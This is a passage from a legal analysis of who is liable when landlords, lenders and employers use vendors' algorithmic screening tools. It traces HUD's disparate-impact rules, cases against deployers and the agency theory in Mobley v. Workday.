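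The plaintiff's rebuttal would have been hard to use as well. It appears in HUD's explanation but not in the proposed regulation. To show misuse, an applicant would need to prove a departure from the vendor's instructions, which the applicant has probably never seen. To show that a use is unique, the applicant would need to know how the vendor's other customers use the score. A cutoff of 700 is not unique if hundreds of landlords have chosen it, even when it is the main cause of the disparity.

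### HUD's two reasons and the objections

HUD's main concern was that the user might be unable to defend the model. A landlord may not know why the maker chose particular factors, or even what they are, and so could lose "even where a perfectly rational reason exists" for using the model. HUD also argued that suing the user fixes too little, because only the losing landlord would stop using the model, whereas a successful suit against its maker would remove the disparity from the whole industry.

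Landlords often do lack this information, but they chose the product and could have asked for evidence that it works before buying it. The 2013 test gives them a reason to ask, because they will need that evidence if someone sues, and the third-party model defense would have removed that reason. Commenters warned HUD that companies would adopt outside algorithms without testing the results, and that vendors, who want repeat business, had little incentive to give candid advice about disparities. Another part of the proposal would have made it even safer for defendants not to know about disparities, because no one could have held their failure to collect demographic data against them.

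HUD's concern is more persuasive for small deployers. The owner of ten apartments has little chance of getting a validation study from a national vendor. Some commenters suggested instead requiring vendors to indemnify their customers for losses from discrimination claims. The applicant could then still recover from the landlord, and the company best able to fix the model would bear the cost.

HUD's argument for suing the developer is also partly persuasive, since the developer is usually the party that can search for a less discriminatory version of the model. But it works only if applicants can sue the developer and win, and it is unclear whether the Fair Housing Act covers companies that build or sell scores. The proposal would have shielded the user from liability without making anyone else liable. Some commenters asked HUD to confirm that a developer could be liable even if it did not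 make or buy loans. Others expected vendors to blame their customers for misusing the product. An applicant might then lose suits against both the landlord and the vendor, because the vendor supplied the model but the landlord chose the cutoff.

HUD also seems to have had no need to excuse the landlord in order to hold the vendor liable. More than one party can cause an injury, as commenters pointed out when they objected to a related defense for defendants whose discretion a third party had limited. HUD could have kept the landlord liable and clarified that the vendor might be liable too.

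Secrecy would have made either lawsuit harder. Commenters expected developers to invoke trade secret law, and pointed out that this would hurt plaintiffs most at the pleading stage, when they must describe the problem without access to the model. One suggestion was to let plaintiffs examine models under confidentiality protections. A much more demanding one was to require developers to publish their models, including the weight given to each factor.

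Some objectors also doubted that HUD had the power to create safe harbors. They cited *Graoch*, a 2007 decision in which the Sixth Circuit found nothing in the Fair Housing Act instructing courts to make exceptions for particular practices. HUD replied that the defenses in its final rule only described situations in which a defendant could not be liable as the plaintiff claimed. By then HUD had dropped all three model defenses, so it did not have to make that argument for a landlord who used a score that produced an unjustified disparity.

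### The case for certainty and wider credit

Supporters mostly argued for the proposal as a whole, not for the model defenses. Landlords wanted some assurance that their screening policies complied with the law. Commenters told HUD that a single costly lawsuit could drive a small bank out of mortgage lending and that small landlords were tempted to leave the business. HUD had argued in 2019 that models can be "an invaluable tool" for extending credit to people whom lenders had underserved. If fear of lawsuits kept lenders from using such models, some of those people would not get credit.

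A lender whose model predicts default well, and for which no less discriminatory alternative exists, should already win under the 2013 test. The third-party model defense would therefore have changed the outcome mainly when nobody could justify the model, or when a justification existed but the user could not obtain it or afford to present it. Only the second situation is a good reason for the defense, and an indemnity from the vendor would help there without leaving the applicant uncompensated. The defense might also have ended some cases sooner, which matters to a small defendant even if it would eventually win. But with terms as vague as "recognized third party," the parties might have spent much of the time saved arguing over whether the defense applied.

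The industry was divided over the rule. National Mortgage News' *HUD finalizes contentious revamp of fair lending rule with one tweak* quotes HUD's prediction that legal clarity would "stimulate mortgage credit," but also reports a split between larger and smaller lenders. According to Center for Responsible Lending's *Trump Administration Guts Critical Anti-Discrimination Tool*, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Quicken Loans, which were among the companies the added certainty was supposed to help, had all urged HUD not to issue the final rule, as had the National Association of Realtors.

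### The outcome-prediction defense

The final rule of September 24, 2020 contained none of the three model defenses. HUD concluded that they "would likely have been unnecessarily broad in their effect," and that addressing algorithms more directly was premature while the law was still developing. HUD did not take up the requests to confirm developers' liability or to require indemnities.

HUD replaced them with a defense for any practice intended to predict an outcome, whether or not it used a model. The defendant would show that the prediction served a valid interest and that the predicted outcome did not have a disparate impact on the protected group, compared with similarly situated people outside it. In HUD's example, a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. If its model were stricter toward Black applicants than their actual risk justified, those it approved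 would be unusually safe borrowers and would default less often than white borrowers. If 2% of the Black borrowers and 4% of the white borrowers default, the model looks too strict toward Black applicants. If 4% of both groups default, HUD would infer that the model is not too strict, and the defense could succeed.

This inference can fail because it compares averages, while the fairness of a cutoff depends on the people near it. In the invented figures below, the model overstates the risk of Black applicants whose true chance of default is 10%, so it rejects all of them but approves white applicants with the same risk.

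| True chance of default | White borrowers approved | White defaults | Black borrowers approved | Black defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 200 | 2 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 400 | 20 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) | 600 | 22 (3.7%) |

Black borrowers default slightly more often on average because fewer of them are in the safest group. HUD's comparison would clear the model even though it holds Black applicants to a stricter standard. A court might avoid this by reading "similarly situated" to mean people with the same risk, but it would then need a measure of risk that did not come from the disputed model.

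The landlord with the 600 cutoff would also have needed to compare how often its Black and white tenants missed rent. A landlord with forty apartments has too few tenants for that comparison, though its vendor might have enough data. If the score predicts eviction filings rather than missed payments, the records may be biased, because some landlords may file sooner against tenants of one race. A score that accurately predicts those filings would then pass the test by reproducing the bias.

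HUD's replacement defense was better designed than the third-party model defense. It depended on evidence about outcomes, and HUD noted that who created the algorithm no longer mattered. It also had a limit that the earlier defense lacked: according to the ABA Banking Journal (2020), it would fail if the plaintiff showed that a less discriminatory practice would produce the same outcome without materially greater costs or burdens for the defendant. But New America's *HUD's New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination* argued that the new defense would make it particularly hard for victims of algorithmic discrimination to bring their cases. Linda Jun of the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, quoted in American Banker's *HUD finalizes contentious revamp of fair lending rule with one tweak*, thought a few things had improved but called the rule as a whole "extremely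 dangerous."

Jun's concern about the whole rule seems justified, because its general test would have protected most landlords without any special defense. A plaintiff would have had to allege, from the start, facts showing that the practice was arbitrary, artificial and unnecessary. The landlord would then only have had to produce evidence that the score advanced a valid interest, which could be profit, and not, as before, prove that the score was necessary. A landlord that knew almost nothing about its vendor's model could probably have met this burden by explaining that it wanted tenants who pay. HUD took the lighter burden from *Wards Cove*, reasoning that Congress had overridden that decision in 1991 for employment but not for housing. Once the landlord met it, the plaintiff would have had to prove either that the interest was not valid or that a less discriminatory practice would work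 equally well without materially greater costs or burdens.

### Practices that the law requires

The 2020 rule kept a narrower defense based on someone else's decision. A defendant could show that its practice was reasonably necessary to comply with a third party's requirement, such as a statute, a court order or binding government guidance. A landlord could use this defense if a city ordinance required it to reject applicants with certain convictions, but not if the ordinance only permitted it to consider convictions, because the choice would still be the landlord's.

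In 2019 HUD described the third-party model defense as similar to this defense for binding requirements. The similarity is slight, because a landlord must obey an ordinance but can buy a different tenant score or stop using scores. HUD left the list of binding requirements open-ended, so a lender might have argued that an investor's insistence on a particular credit score counted too. But HUD also wrote that the defense was not available in traditional principal-agent relationships, and an ordinary purchase of a score imposes no requirement on the buyer.

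The two defenses would also have left victims in different positions. HUD argued that when a law mandates discrimination, the best remedy is to change the law, since one case can then affect everyone the law binds. This resembles its earlier argument for suing a model's maker. However, HUD could point out that applicants can file complaints with it about governments or sue them under the Fair Housing Act, while it had no equally clear route to offer against a model's maker.

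### The injunction and the return of the 2013 test

The rule was due to take effect on October 26, 2020. On October 22, the National Fair Housing Alliance sued to stop it, together with a California fair housing group and the consulting firm BLDS. The alliance's *Complaint* (2020) accused HUD of discarding five decades of settled law. On October 25, in a separate case, *Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. HUD*, a federal district court in Massachusetts issued a preliminary injunction that postponed the rule's effective date and barred HUD from implementing it while the lawsuit continued. The injunction was not a final ruling that the rule was unlawful, but HUD (2021), under a new administration, confirmed that the 2020 rule "never took effect" and proposed to bring back the 2013 version.

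HUD (2023) completed the reinstatement on March 31, after receiving another 10,113 comments. The 2013 test had never stopped applying, so the landlord still had to be able to justify its use of the score and still could not rely on the outcome-prediction defense or the vendor's reputation.

### The proposal to have no rule

HUD (2026) proposed on January 14 to delete the reinstated test without replacing it, following the executive order on disparate impact described earlier. It argued that the regulation no longer reflects current case law. It also relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court held that courts must interpret statutes themselves and need not defer to an agency's reading. On this view, courts rather than HUD should decide what the Fair Housing Act requires.

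Some of HUD's reasoning is hard to reconcile. It wrote that its past rules presumed unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups, but the 2013 test requires a plaintiff to prove that a particular practice caused the difference. It also wrote that the deletion would not affect anyone's rights or obligations, and gave this as a reason to allow 30 days for comments instead of the usual minimum of 60. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments To HUD on DI Proposal* (2026) objected that HUD had made up its mind in advance, quoting Secretary Scott Turner's statement that the rule was "headed for the ash heap of history."

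On August 10, HUD (2026) still described the deletion as a proposal and also proposed removing the disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of HUD funding. Comments on the second proposal were open until October 9, according to Williams (2026) of the National Low Income Housing Coalition. HUD does not appear to have finalized either proposal by early December 2026, so the 2013 test apparently remains in the regulations, although HUD is very unlikely to enforce it.

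If HUD deletes the test, a landlord that buys a score will not gain a defense. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) notes that HUD does not claim that disparate-impact suits are legally invalid. Private plaintiffs could still bring them under *Inclusive Communities*, but what each side must show would depend more on the court. Some courts already demand a lot from plaintiffs. In *Ellis v. City of Minneapolis* (2017), the Eighth Circuit dismissed a challenge to the city's housing code because the plaintiffs had not alleged facts showing that the code was arbitrary or unnecessary. An applicant in such a court might have to explain why a score is arbitrary before learning how it works.

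A landlord could also revive the idea behind HUD's 2019 defense by arguing from *Inclusive Communities* that the vendor's model caused the disparity, not the landlord's own policy. The argument looks weak for a landlord that chose both the score and the cutoff. The Court's example concerned an agency whose discretion was limited by federal law, and a vendor does not limit a landlord's discretion by selling it a product.

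## What the employer, landlord or lender still answers for

A company that uses a screening product to choose among applicants is generally as liable for a disparate impact as if it had built the product. HUD proposed an exception for housing but abandoned it, and the Supreme Court has refused to read one into Title VII. An employer that buys a biased ranking tool therefore has to defend the tool in court, often needing evidence that only the vendor has.

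### Why buying the tool does not shift the liability

Under Title VII, a plaintiff must show that the employer "uses" a practice that causes a disparate impact. The employer need not have designed it. In *Griggs*, Duke Power defended its use of the Wonderlic test by citing a clause in Title VII that lets employers act on the results of "any professionally developed ability test." The Supreme Court held that the clause protects only tests related to the job.

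The closest precedent for an employer that buys an AI product is probably *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983). Arizona let its employees buy retirement annuities from several insurers it had picked. All of them used separate mortality tables for men and women, so a woman received less each month than a man who had saved the same amount. Arizona had not written the tables, and insurers on the open market generally used similar ones. The Court still found a violation, reasoning that an employer cannot excuse a discriminatory plan by saying that no third party would offer a fair one. A mortality table is a simple predictive model, and the state's position resembled that of an employer using an industry-standard score. But *Norris* was a disparate treatment case because the tables openly used sex, which most screening models do not do.

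The Americans with Disabilities Act is more explicit. It defines discrimination to include an employer taking part in "a contractual or other arrangement" that has the effect of subjecting its own applicants to discrimination.

A landlord that turns someone away because of a vendor's score has itself refused to rent. If a property manager does the screening, the landlord is usually liable for the manager's conduct too, because the Supreme Court applied ordinary agency rules to the Fair Housing Act in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles rejected loan applicants to specific reasons, so a lender that cannot get those reasons from its vendor's model may break the law even if the model treats every group fairly.

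The default rule is weaker for intentional discrimination. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a hypothetical from the court in Mobley's case, in which a vendor secretly designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the software do not intend to discriminate, so they have not committed disparate treatment. They could still face a disparate-impact claim, for which Title VII allows remedies such as back pay and court orders but not punitive damages or compensation for distress.

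### Justifying a tool the employer cannot inspect

An employer can show that a tool is job related and consistent with business necessity without seeing the model's code. The most direct evidence is a study comparing people's scores with how well they do the job, which requires only the scores and a fair measure of performance. The employer could score its current staff, or score new hires and measure their performance later.

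Few employers hire enough people to check whether a test's scores predict performance in their own jobs. Researchers measure the link between scores and performance as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A realistic figure for a personality test is 0.2. A study needs about 194 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small at the usual 5% significance level. An employer that hires ten people a year for a job would need more than nineteen years to reach that number. It would also have no performance data on the applicants it rejected, which makes a real relationship harder to detect.

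Most deployers therefore depend on the vendor's study. The Uniform Guidelines allow this under certain conditions:

- The study must meet the Guidelines' technical standards and clearly show that the test is valid.
- The workers in the study must do substantially the same major tasks as the people the employer is hiring, as shown by an analysis of both jobs.
- The study must examine whether the test is fair to each racial, ethnic and sex group that forms a significant part of the employer's labor market, where such an examination is feasible.

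The Guidelines do not accept a publisher's reputation, promotional literature or figures on how widely employers use a test in place of this evidence. They also warn that evidence good enough to justify a pass mark may not justify ranking people by score, as many AI products do. A study describes only the version of the model the vendor tested. If the vendor has retrained the model since, the employer needs some reason to think the results still hold.

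The Supreme Court examined this kind of evidence in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A North Carolina paper mill used the Wonderlic test and adopted a national norm, a score of 18, as its cutoff without checking whether the test suited its jobs. Shortly before trial, it hired a psychologist to validate its tests. The Court found the study inadequate because it covered only some of the jobs, mostly senior ones, and compared scores with supervisors' rankings that followed no clear standard. The workers studied were also experienced and white, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

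An employer today could make the same mistakes by accepting a vendor's default cutoff and relying on a study of another employer's workforce. A study of call-center staff at one bank might justify using the product for another bank's call center, but it would be much weaker support for using it to hire warehouse supervisors, even if the vendor markets it for both jobs.

These demands may soon weaken. If the EEOC rescinds its part of the Guidelines, *Albemarle* will remain precedent, but the Court relied heavily on EEOC guidelines in deciding it. An employer would be unwise to rely on the Office of Legal Counsel's looser standard of justification before a court adopts it.

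### Cases against deployers

Deployers can still be liable for disparate impact even though the EEOC has withdrawn from such cases. In October 2025, an Amazon worker sued the agency over its withdrawal (Elletson, 2025, *Worker Says EEOC Disparate Impact Retreat Shirks Bias Law*). According to Mondaq, the court held that she lacked standing to challenge the EEOC for closing her investigation, but suggested that she could sue Amazon directly under Title VII.

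Four cases show how plaintiffs and state officials have chosen whom to pursue over automated screening.

| Case | Main theory | Outside vendor | Vendor sued? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* | Intentional age discrimination | None identified | No | Settled in 2023 for $365,000 |
| *Harper v. Sirius XM* | Disparate impact and intentional race discrimination | iCIMS | No | Pending as of August 2026 |
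| Massachusetts and Earnest | Unfair practices, including disparate impact in lending | None identified | No | Settled in 2025 for $2.5 million |
| *Jones v. MarketStar* | Disparate impact and intentional discrimination, by race and disability | Aon | Yes | Filed in December 2025 |

**iTutorGroup**, a group of three affiliated companies, hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC (2023) alleged that the group had programmed its application software to reject older applicants automatically, with age limits of 55 for women and 60 for men, and that it rejected more than 200 people this way. According to Legal Dive, one applicant was rejected immediately, reapplied about a day later with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical information, and was offered an interview.

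iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing. By the time of the settlement it had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that the consent decree barred it from asking for birth dates before making an offer if it resumed. The payment came to at most about $1,800 per rejected applicant.

Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement* quotes the agency's then-chair, Charlotte Burrows: "Even when technology automates the discrimination, the employer is still responsible." But the case is weak evidence about AI because, as Seyfarth Shaw pointed out, the complaint described a simple age cutoff and never mentioned AI or machine learning. Changing one birth date exposed the rule, but a trained model that combines many inputs would be much harder to catch this way. Since the discrimination was allegedly intentional,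 a similar case would still fit the EEOC's current priorities.

**Harper v. Sirius XM.** Arshon Harper, who is Black, applied for about 150 jobs at the broadcaster Sirius XM. Workforce Bulletin's *Artificial Intelligence Bias* reports his claim that the company rejected him for all but one. Fisher Phillips' *Another Employer Faces AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2025) identifies the hiring software as the iCIMS Applicant Tracking System. Harper alleges that it scored applicants on facts such as their schools, work histories and zip codes, which stood in for race. He wants to represent a class of Black applicants and asks the court to make Sirius XM stop using the system or change it substantially. He also seeks punitive damages, for which he would have to prove intent.

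Harper filed the case himself in August 2025, and lawyers began representing him in September. According to the docket on PacerMonitor (2025), Sirius XM asked in January 2026 for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based only on what the two sides had alleged. Harper's lawyers responded with three iCIMS product guides, including one about New York City's law on automated hiring tools. At this stage, a plaintiff may have little besides such guides to show how a vendor's software works.

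Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026) reported that *Harper* was still pending on August 17 and concluded from it that employers cannot escape Title VII by outsourcing their technology. That is a fair statement of the law, but *Harper* does not yet support it, because the case so far shows only that a plaintiff chose to sue the employer and not the vendor.

Earnest, a student-loan company, both developed and deployed the models it used to approve and price loans. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office sets out the state's allegations, all of which Earnest denied. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model gave weight to the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. The default rates came from the US Department of Education,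 but Earnest decided to use them to score individual borrowers.

The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and had designed a later model partly to reproduce its earlier, arbitrary decisions. Until June 2023, the company automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card. Some rejection notices gave the wrong reason because the true one was missing from a drop-down menu. In other cases, employees had to guess why a model had declined someone.

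Massachusetts alleged that the default-rate input violated federal credit law and was also an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection statute. It treated the failure to test as unfair in itself. Other lenders could still face such state-law claims even if federal agencies and courts narrow disparate impact liability in lending. The case settled without a court ruling on either theory, so it sets no precedent.

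The student loan lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement announced on July 10, 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). It also agreed to test its models every year and after events such as a model update. It must keep records of each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction and the final decision. Earnest may hire an outside firm to review its compliance but "remains fully responsible" for it, and it must not knowingly let companies acting on its behalf do what the settlement forbids.

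**Jones v. MarketStar.** The newest of the four cases names both the employer and the test vendor. Dustin Jones, a biracial man with autism and other diagnoses, applied in February 2023 to be a sales engineer at MarketStar, an outsourcing company. He had to take a personality test and a game-like cognitive test from Aon, a large vendor. His *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that MarketStar set automatic cutoffs and never validated the tests for its own jobs, even though Aon's technical manuals reported racial gaps in scores.

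The alleged gap between Black and white test-takers on the cognitive test is about half a standard deviation. As in the earlier hiring example, the impact ratio would depend heavily on the cutoff. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that passes 80% of white applicants gives a ratio of about 0.79, and one that passes 20% gives about 0.45. The complaint's comparison of average scores with the four-fifths guideline proves little, because the guideline concerns selection rates.

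Causation is a harder problem for Jones. After taking the tests, he interviewed with a recruiter and several MarketStar employees, so the tests evidently did not screen him out before he met anyone. He heard nothing more after February 27, and he alleges only on "information and belief" that the tests affected the final decision. His point about local validation is not decisive either, because the Guidelines would let MarketStar rely on an Aon study of sufficiently similar jobs. MarketStar would have to produce such a study, and Aon is the company most likely to have one.

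### Connecticut's rule on AI as a defense

Connecticut has written part of the default rule into its employment discrimination law. Section 13 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (SB 5, 2026) took effect on October 1, 2026. Under it, using automated decision technology "shall not be a defense against a complaint alleging a discriminatory practice." The rule applies only when the technology is a substantial factor in an employment decision, such as when its score meaningfully changes who gets hired.

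The provision is part of the paragraph on discrimination by employers and their agents in hiring, firing, pay and working conditions. It does not extend to landlords or lenders, or to the separate paragraphs on employment agencies and on people who aid discrimination. It also does not make the use of AI unlawful or create a presumption that a tool is biased. An employer can presumably still argue that its tool is job related, because that would be defending the tool's merits, not the mere fact that software made the choice.

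CBIA's *Connecticut Regulates AI in Employment Decision Making* advises that employers may be responsible even when the output came from a third party's platform. The law's text does not mention third parties, but this reading seems right because the definition of the technology does not distinguish between tools that are bought and tools built in-house.

The next sentence of the act, which may have more practical effect, allows the state's human rights commission or a court to consider evidence of anti-bias testing, including its quality, how recent it was, what it found and how the employer responded. This does not create a safe harbor, and the evidence can help either side. It would help an employer that found a low impact ratio and changed the cutoff, but it would help the plaintiff if the employer had done nothing about that ratio. The act does not specify who must do the testing, so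 a vendor's results could count, but an old test on other employers' applicants would presumably carry little weight.

### Whether the deployer should answer alone

There are good reasons to hold the deployer liable. It decides whether to buy the tool, where to set the cutoff and whom to hire, and it knows what the job requires. Workday makes a version of this argument, saying that its customers set the hiring criteria and make the decisions. Rejected applicants also know the deployer's name but may never learn which vendor scored them.

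Making the deployer the only liable party is harder to defend. A company with forty employees has too few hires to validate a score, probably employs no one who could evaluate a vendor's study, and is too small a customer to insist on seeing one. Title VII exempts employers with fewer than fifteen employees, but many larger ones have these same difficulties. The threat of a lawsuit may lead them to stop using the product, or to hope that nobody sues, more often than it leads to better testing.

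The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) said that hiring software is rarely tested for effectiveness or disability discrimination, and recommended that Michigan require audits of vendors as well as employers. If that description is accurate, employers' existing liability has not been enough to produce much testing.

It makes more sense to keep even small deployers liable and give vendors their own reason to test. If small deployers were excused, their applicants would lose the one defendant they can easily identify. A deployer can try to recover its losses from the vendor by contract, but small companies are the least able to negotiate such a clause, even though they need it most.

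## Suing a hiring-software vendor as the employer's agent

An applicant who wants to hold a vendor liable for a biased screening product must first show that an employment statute covers the vendor. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of this question. Derek Mobley sued in federal court in San Francisco in February 2023, arguing that Workday acted as the agent of the employers that turned him down. Judge Rita Lin has let that argument proceed, but so far she has decided only that his allegations would be enough if true. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone or that it was any employer's agent.

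### Mobley's allegations

Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarizes Mobley's allegations. Mobley graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. From 2017 he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday. He typically found a posting on a site such as LinkedIn, followed a link to a Workday page on the employer's website, and submitted a résumé that listed Morehouse and his graduation year, 1995. Many of the jobs also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. Mobley has anxiety and depression, and alleges that people with these conditions tend to do worse on such tests.

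While Mobley was a contractor at Hewlett Packard, he applied for a job there whose requirements allegedly matched those of his existing role, and the company rejected him the next month. He also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

Mobley's first complaint failed in January 2024. Lin found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and according to the law firm Proskauer (2024), she could not tell "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging. Mobley then alleged that Workday's tools shared a component that had learned from biased data and discriminated no matter which employer used it. In July 2024 Lin found this plausible. The jobs were in many industries, but all the employers used Workday. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. also suggested that no person had made the decision.

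This was enough for the case to proceed, but it would be weak evidence at trial. If an applicant has a 5% chance of passing each initial screening, independently of the others, the chance of failing a hundred in a row is about 0.6%. If the chance of passing is 2%, the chance of failing all hundred rises to about 13%, and many people would have a record like Mobley's without any discrimination. A fast rejection also doesn't show who set the criterion. An employer might have set the software to reject everyone without a certain license, and it could reject someone in the middle of the night without a model scoring anyone.

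### How a vendor becomes an agent

The agency argument starts with the wording of three federal statutes. Title VII, the ADEA (on age discrimination) and the ADA (on disability discrimination) all count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Since all three forbid employers to discriminate, Lin concluded that they forbid agents to do so too.

The next step is delegation, meaning that the employer has handed over a function it traditionally performed itself. Lin relied on appeals courts elsewhere in the country that had held outside companies liable on this ground. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association* (1982), for example, the Second Circuit held liable a company that administered retirement benefits using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. *Norris*, discussed earlier, held the employer liable for tables of this kind.

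Finally, Mobley had to allege that employers had delegated part of hiring to Workday. He cited Workday's website, which advertised that its software could automatically advance candidates or "disposition" them, a term that includes rejecting them. Lin concluded that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in deciding who moved forward rather than merely applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way." It did not matter to her that a program did this instead of a person. If it did, she reasoned, the administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer a system that calculated lower benefits for women.

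Lin also explained which software companies are not agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, neither the company that made the spreadsheet nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has any part in the choice.

Many hiring products fall between a spreadsheet and the system Mobley describes. If an employer tells its software to award ten points for a degree and two for each year of experience, the employer has written the rule, and the vendor resembles the spreadsheet maker. If a trained model determines how much a degree counts, the vendor has supplied the rule and is probably an agent under Lin's reasoning, even if both products show the recruiter the same kind of score.

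### Why two other claims failed

Mobley also argued that Workday was an employment agency. The statutes use that term for those who regularly "procure" employees for employers, and Lin read "procure" to mean finding candidates. Mobley had found the postings himself, and Workday became involved only when he applied. Lin dismissed this claim without allowing him to amend it.

This distinction helped Mobley's agency argument. Workday had objected that if outside companies could be liable as agents, Congress would have had no reason to cover employment agencies separately. Lin answered that an employment agency finds candidates and refers them to employers, and is liable if it refuses to refer someone for a prohibited reason. An agent does part of what the employer would otherwise do, such as rejecting applicants.

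The claims of intentional discrimination failed for a different reason. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under Ninth Circuit precedent, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Under this reasoning, a vendor does not commit disparate treatment merely by continuing to sell a product after discovering a disparity. Lin said Mobley could ask to restore the intentional discrimination claims if he found evidence of intent. For now, his federal case depends on disparate impact.

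Mobley's remaining theory was that Workday was an "indirect employer." Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* describes this as a claim that Workday could interfere with an applicant's relationship with the actual employer. Lin did not rule on this theory because the agency theory was sufficient.

### Whether "any agent" makes the agent itself liable

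Workday's main precedent against the agency theory is *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the ADEA. Workday argued that the word "agent" therefore only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. In her July 2024 order, Lin held that Workday had waived this argument by not raising it until the hearing, but she answered it anyway.

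*Miller* gave two reasons for protecting supervisors. Congress had exempted small employers because of their limited resources, so it probably did not mean for individual employees to pay. Suing supervisors was also unnecessary, because an employer that has to pay for a supervisor's discrimination will quickly correct it. Lin found that neither reason protects Workday, because it is not an individual with limited resources and Mobley did not allege that its customers closely controlled its tools.

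She added the hypothetical, mentioned earlier, of a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. If only employers can be liable, no one is liable for that intentional discrimination. This is a good argument for covering vendors in general, but it doesn't quite fit the disparate-impact claims that survived, because the employer is already liable for disparate impact whether or not it knew. The stronger reason to hold the vendor liable too is that an employer usually can't retrain a vendor's model the way it can discipline a supervisor.

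Workday's reading is more reasonable than the order suggests. A supervisor is an agent in the ordinary sense, so *Miller* means that courts in the Ninth Circuit already do not apply "any agent" literally, and the plain wording alone can't settle the question. It makes sense to treat a large company differently from an individual supervisor, but the Ninth Circuit has not yet decided whether the statutes do so.

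Chang overstates the Supreme Court's support by listing the Court among those that have applied the agency theory to outside companies. In the cited passage, a footnote in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Court remarked that employers can't avoid their responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programs to "corporate shells." The remark concerned the employer's own liability, and the Court did not hold an outside company liable.

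### Controlling a model the employer cannot inspect

Lin asked which function the employer had delegated. She did not work through the common-law definition of an agent, which also requires control. Chang does so using the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law. Under section 1.01, an agency relationship has four elements:

1. The principal (here, the employer) shows that it wants the agent to act for it.
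2. The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
3. The agent is subject to the principal's control.
4. The agent agrees, or simply performs the service.

Chang thinks the first, second and fourth requirements are easy to establish. The employer signs a contract and uploads its job postings, and Workday screens applicants to help fill the employer's jobs. The third requirement, control, is harder to establish because the employer can't see the model's decision rules or supervise each score.

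Agency law has long covered agents whose work the principal can't fully direct. A lawyer is the client's agent even if the client can't check the lawyer's reasoning. According to the *Restatement*'s comments, a principal can lack control over an agent's professional judgment, and a right of control counts even if the principal never uses it. But the principal must be able to give instructions after the relationship begins. Chang argues that employers have enough control because they can end the contract, switch features off, change the settings, audit the results and override individual recommendations.

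Two other points support Chang's argument. First, an agent does not have to be an employee. The Tenth Circuit has contrasted the "minimal level of control" needed for agency with the much closer control that makes someone an employee. Second, a vendor can be an agent even if its contract calls it an independent contractor.

The inability to inspect a model therefore seems unlikely to rule out agency by itself. But some of the powers on Chang's list are very weak evidence of agency. Any customer can stop buying a product, and anyone who buys a credit score can ignore it. If such powers were enough to establish agency, almost every company that sells information would be its customers' agent. The power to give instructions during the work is better evidence, because an ordinary seller does not have to follow them. Whether Workday's customers have this power in a meaningful sense depends on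 their contracts and on what the settings can change.

Employers' control over Workday creates a difficulty for each side. Mobley needs employers to have enough control to make Workday their agent, but Lin distinguished *Miller* partly because Mobley had not alleged that employers tightly controlled Workday's tools. Workday emphasizes that customers configure its features, which supports its claim that it only carries out their wishes but is also evidence of the control that agency requires.

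These positions are compatible if the employer controls the assignment and the model controls how each applicant scores. Chang calls this "Functional Control Inversion" and describes it as the logic behind Lin's order. Lin did not use the term, and a higher court that started from the *Restatement* might examine control more closely than she did.

### The EEOC's brief and Loper Bright

On April 9, 2024, the EEOC filed an amicus brief (a brief from a non-party) supporting Mobley. The agency argued that he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated at least some hiring decisions to Workday. Like Lin, it addressed whether his allegations were sufficient, not whether they were true.

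In June 2024, *Loper Bright* ended courts' duty to defer to federal agencies, and the EEOC has since retreated from disparate impact. Mobley's theory would now be vulnerable if it had depended on deference to the EEOC.

Chang argues convincingly that it does not. Neither Mobley's complaint nor Lin's orders based the agency theory on deference. The Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992) that when Congress uses a common-law term without defining it, courts should normally give it its common-law meaning. "Agent" is such a term, and under *Loper Bright*, judges must find a statute's best meaning themselves. Chang adds that the EEOC's brief may still persuade a court, but courts consider, among other things, whether an agency's position is consistent with its later ones, so the EEOC's retreat could reduce the brief's weight.

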